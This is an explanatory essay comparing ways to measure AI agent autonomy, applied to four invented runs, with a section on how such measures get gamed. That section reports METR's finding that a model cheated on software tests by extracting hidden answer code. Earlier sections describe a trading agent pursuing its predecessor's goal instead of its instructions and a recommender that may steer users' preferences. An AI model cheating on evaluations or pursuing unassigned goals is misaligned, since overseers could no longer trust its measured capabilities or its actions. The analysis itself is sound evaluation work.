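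Goal-directedness is even harder to measure when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that watch each other while they look for cheese. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether it's bluffing. When agents influence each other like this, the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for deployed agents because they constantly deal with people and other software.

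A goal-based measure is worth calculating when the result alone can't show what the agent was trying to do. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that may be trying to change its users' preferences, where nobody knows in advance which preferences to look for. Most users, however, know what they asked for. A developer who wants a report repaired can check the report, and doesn't need to calculate how well the goal of repairing it predicts each command.

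Such measures can also reveal problems that don't appear in the other figures. Suppose two copies of a trading agent each work for six hours, make 300 tool calls and never ask for help. The first follows its instructions to maximise profit. The second has taken over a fund from a weaker agent and still buys the low-emission stocks that its predecessor preferred. Both have the same running time, number of steps, intervention rate and autonomy level, but on Menon and colleagues' scale the first could score 0 and the second close to 1.

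## The measures applied to the same four runs

The two trading agents had matching logs and opposite goals. A more common problem is that runs look very different and which one ranks as the most autonomous depends on the measure. The four runs below are invented, with round numbers, and all of them succeed.

- Run A: a model reasons for 40 minutes about one hard question and answers it without calling a tool.
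- Run B: a monitor checks a server every five minutes for 24 hours and records whether it is up.
- Run C: a coding agent fixes a fault in a program in 15 minutes. A person approves one command.
- Run D: twenty agents research a problem for three hours and choose their own subproblems. A person sends them two messages along the way.

The table gives each run's rank in brackets. The run with the highest value ranks first, except for human messages, where the run with the fewest ranks first. Expert time is the measure of task length.

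| Invented run | Running time | Tokens | Iterations | Expert time | Human messages after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one question | 40 minutes (3) | 600,000 (2) | 0 (4) | 2 hours (3) | 0 (joint 1) |
| B: server monitor | 24 hours (1) | 144,000 (4) | 288 (2) | 1 minute per check (4) | 0 (joint 1) |
| C: coding agent | 15 minutes (4) | 300,000 (3) | 30 (3) | 4 hours (2) | 1 (3) |
| D: research team | 3 hours (2) | 40 million (1) | 3,000 (1) | 80 hours (1) | 2 (4) |

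Autonomy levels and goal-directedness are missing because neither can be determined from these figures. An autonomy level depends on the options the person had, and the log records only the actions they took. Goal-directedness can't be inferred from B's behaviour, because the rule "check every five minutes" predicts that behaviour at least as well as the goal "keep the server running" does.

### Why the order changes

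B comes first on running time only because nobody stopped it. If each check takes ten seconds, B works for only 48 minutes of its 24 hours, and excluding idle time puts D first. Counting agent-hours also puts D first, since D has 60 and B has 24.

D uses 67 times as many tokens as A, so it would probably still rank first under a different counting rule. A ranks above C because it uses twice as many tokens, although C changed a program and A changed nothing outside itself. B ranks last because a check uses only 500 tokens.

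B ran 288 iterations and C ran 30, but B would have made its next check whatever the last one found. If the server stayed up all day and repeated calls with the same result don't count, B's total falls to 1, below C's. D ran the most iterations, 3,000, but it can fall behind B if only the longest chain counts. If D's iterations are divided equally among twenty agents working in parallel, its longest chain is 150 steps, about half of B's.

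Task length ranks D first and B last, as most people would probably expect. The ranking depends on what counts as one task. B's checks are separate one-minute jobs, but together they take 4.8 hours, more than C's four. D's 80 hours count as one task only if the subproblems depend on one another. If they were twenty independent subproblems of equal size, each would take an expert four hours, and D would tie with C. None of these figures is a time horizon, which requires success rates over many tasks.

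D ranks last on human messages because it received two, but it received them over 60 agent-hours, whereas C needed an approval within a quarter of an hour. Per agent-hour, C had 120 times as many interventions as D. The table also has no column for who chose the work. D's agents picked their own subproblems, which is more initiative than any other run showed.

### One score for everything

A buyer or regulator may still want a single number. One simple way is to give each run three points for coming first on a measure, two for second, one for third and none for last, splitting the points when runs tie. A run's score is the weighted average of its points across the measures.

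| Weights | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each measure | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | D, B, A, C |
| Task length 60%, the others 10% each | 1.15 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.6 | D, C, A, B |
| Running time 40%, human messages 40%, the rest shared equally | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | B, A, D, C |
| Human messages 80%, tokens 20% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | A, B, C, D |

A company that pays for finished work might choose the weights in the second row, and one that worries about unattended software might choose those in the third. B moves from last in the second row to first in the third. Tokens, iterations and task length all tend to grow with the size of a job, so giving each measure an equal 20% weight isn't neutral. It makes size about 60% of the score. No choice of weights puts C first, although it is the only run that repaired anything.

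Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to stop one strength from hiding a weakness. The scale has ten axes, including autonomy, planning, memory and economic output, each scored from 0 to 1. A weighted geometric mean combines them:

index = (*x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*₁₀^*w*₁₀)^(1 / total weight)

With two equally weighted axes at 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3. A zero on any axis with a positive weight makes the index zero. With the points above, all four invented runs would therefore score zero, because each comes last on at least one axis.

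Chojecki scores each axis between two fixed reference points instead of by rank, but zeros would still be common. The lower reference point is typically the result of a well-tuned single agent, so a system that only matches it on one axis scores zero there, which makes its whole index zero. The two lowest levels, fixed automation and ordinary language-model agents, also score zero for revising themselves, so both have an index of zero and only separate thresholds on the individual axes distinguish them.

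Fixed automation must score at least 0.95 on the autonomy axis, for scripted work, while "full AGI" needs only 0.90. That makes sense for autonomy alone, since a simple script like the one that deletes old log files can be highly autonomous, but it is a good reason to look at the axes before the index.

The weights also change with the type of system. For agents that exist only as software, Chojecki sets the weight for physical action to zero and raises those for planning, memory and tool use, so a robot's index and a coding agent's index average different sets of capabilities.

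### Keeping the dimensions apart

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, don't combine their scores. They rate a system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions and call the result an "agentic profile":

- Autonomy: how far it can act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy: how much it can change its environment, and how much that environment matters to people.
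- Goal complexity: whether it can pursue only a simple goal directly, or can also break a hard one into subgoals and balance them.
- Generality: how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

The first four rows below give their own ratings. The other rows apply their definitions to the invented runs, and another rater could easily rate some of these runs a level higher or lower. The generality ratings also depend on assumptions about the system behind each run, because you can't tell from one run what else a system can do.

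| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Invented run A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Invented run B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invented run C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Invented run D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A profile ranks only some pairs. D is at least as high as the other invented runs in every column, and B is the lowest in every column, so no choice of weights could put B above D. The order of A and C depends on the weights, because A is more general while C has more autonomy and efficacy. The order of Waymo's car and Claude also depends on the weights. B stays below D partly because the profile leaves out running time and human messages, the two measures on which B did best.

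B's rating for autonomy is the least certain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 1 describes a system that automates a single task, which fits the monitor. Their higher levels depend on how little oversight a system needs, and B ran for a day without any. AlphaGo also does only one thing, but they put it at level 3. The lower end of the autonomy scale partly measures the range of tasks a system can do, which generality already covers.

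Efficacy combines two ratings, one for the agent's impact and one for its environment. An agent that controls an entire simulation gets a 3, and so does one with minor effects on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that these weightings may need adjusting, and suggest adding speed, scale or reversibility. The scheme fits software poorly. For example, an agent that deletes a live customer database acts in neither their "mediated" environment, where a person has to carry out what the agent proposes, nor their "physical" one, which consists of tangible objects.

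Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the four real systems by judgement and don't report whether other raters would agree. Some of the measures in the first table could make the ratings less subjective. They suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, compared with human effort. They suggest measuring impact by empowerment, scaled from 0 to 1, where values under about a third count as constrained.

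### Once a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Token counts became a clear example in 2026, when Amazon employees reportedly ran trivial tasks on the company's internal AI tool to climb a usage leaderboard (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told them that the counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching anyway.

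A Meta employee built a leaderboard of token use for about 85,000 workers, who used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is an average of roughly 700 million each, or about 18 times the total for run D. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some of them left agents running for hours to raise their token counts, which would also inflate running time.

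Both companies soon dropped the rankings. Fortune (2026) quotes an Amazon executive asking staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." High token use isn't always wasteful. Meta's chief technology officer said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times as productive, though this is a boss's estimate for one engineer. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes companies whose AI costs rose without a similar rise in productivity.

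Iterations are just as easy to inflate, since an agent can split one call into ten. Chojecki's autonomy axis limits the gain by capping the number of uninterrupted actions that count. With a cap of 100, B and D both get full marks, C gets at most 0.3 and A gets zero. Padding beyond the cap doesn't raise the score, but a server monitor and a research team also end up with the same score. Chojecki penalises loops and excessive chatter only in the score for coordination between agents, so a single agent that repeats itself keeps its autonomy score.

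Another defence is to judge the calls as well as count them. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index that gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use a tool. Needless calls should lower that score if someone can reliably recognise them.

A company can reduce its count of human messages by turning off approval prompts or calling them something else. Trumpler and colleagues' autonomy score subtracts for consultation but leaves out collaboration, in which a person and an agent share a task throughout. Relabelling consultation as collaboration would therefore raise the score without giving the agent more freedom. Trumpler and colleagues also suggest adjusting a system during development until its score reaches the desired range, which makes the score a target from the start.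 They recommend monitoring it in use as well.

Task length is harder to fake because the agent has to produce a correct result, but developers can train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that were one to four hours long, the range that included the leading models' horizons that year. The topics were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could buy training data on those topics, and one or two extra successes could raise its model's measured horizon a lot.

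The post doesn't accuse any developer of doing this on purpose. It argues that developers were already working on these skills for other reasons, so the chart may show progress where they tried hardest. In the comments, one of the researchers behind METR's original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate the time horizon. METR's later suites have more tasks, so each one affects the result less, but a developer can still train on similar tasks.

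The model may also cheat without anyone asking it to. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR thinks the prompts in its scaffold may affect how often models cheat. If so, two laboratories using different prompts could get different horizons for the same model, even with the same tasks and scoring rule.

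These tricks make a system look more autonomous or more capable, but a company facing regulation would want its system to look less so. If a law required a human supervisor for any run longer than an hour, B's owner could have the monitor ask for a meaningless click every 55 minutes. If the law instead applied to runs of over ten million tokens, D's owner could register the twenty agents as separate runs of two million tokens each. A developer could also lower its product's autonomy level by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously.

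### Choosing a measure for a decision

*Granting permissions.* The owner of the coding agent in run C may be deciding whether to let it install its repairs without approval. The owner needs to know how much damage a bad repair could do and how often the agent gets similar repairs right. Efficacy covers the potential damage. For reliability, a 50% time horizon is far too lenient, and the owner needs to know whether the agent's success rate on comparable repairs is high enough for the business. Running time and tokens hardly matter. A low consultation rate doesn't show that an agent deserves more authority, because an overconfident agent would also have one.

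The total amount of activity matters for planning supervision. D's agents complete about 17 iterations a minute. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to check each one could check 360 during D's three-hour run, or 12% of them, so D needs software that picks out the risky actions. Checking all 30 of C's iterations would take 15 minutes, as long as the run itself.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for systems at autonomy level 1 and continuous monitoring, with a way to override the system, at level 4. Periodic review sounds right for B, but running time should determine how often B is reviewed. If the monitor breaks just after midnight and nobody checks it until the next midnight, the server could be down all day without anyone knowing.

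A time horizon is the best measure for tracking capability, as long as the tasks, token limits and treatment of cheating stay the same from one model to the next. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that the trend is more reliable than any single value. Records of real use are a poor substitute because they also reflect how much users trust the agent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would use efficacy to decide how strict safety requirements should be, and generality to decide whether a rule should cover one industry or many. Goal complexity affects how an inspector can check a system. To test an agent that only summarises documents, the inspector can compare its summaries with human-written ones. This comparison doesn't work for an agent that has to balance several long-term aims. Such an agent may need closer human oversight or an examination of its internal reasoning.

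Separate thresholds avoid the need for weights. Suppose a rule requires continuous monitoring for any system with efficacy of at least 4, or with efficacy of at least 3 and autonomy of at least 4. It would cover Waymo's car and run D but not run C. The server monitor would be exempt as long as it only observes. If its owner let it restart the server, its efficacy might rise to 3, and the outcome would then depend on its doubtful autonomy rating. It would need monitoring if its autonomy were rated 4 because nobody oversees it, but not if it were rated 1 because it does a single task.
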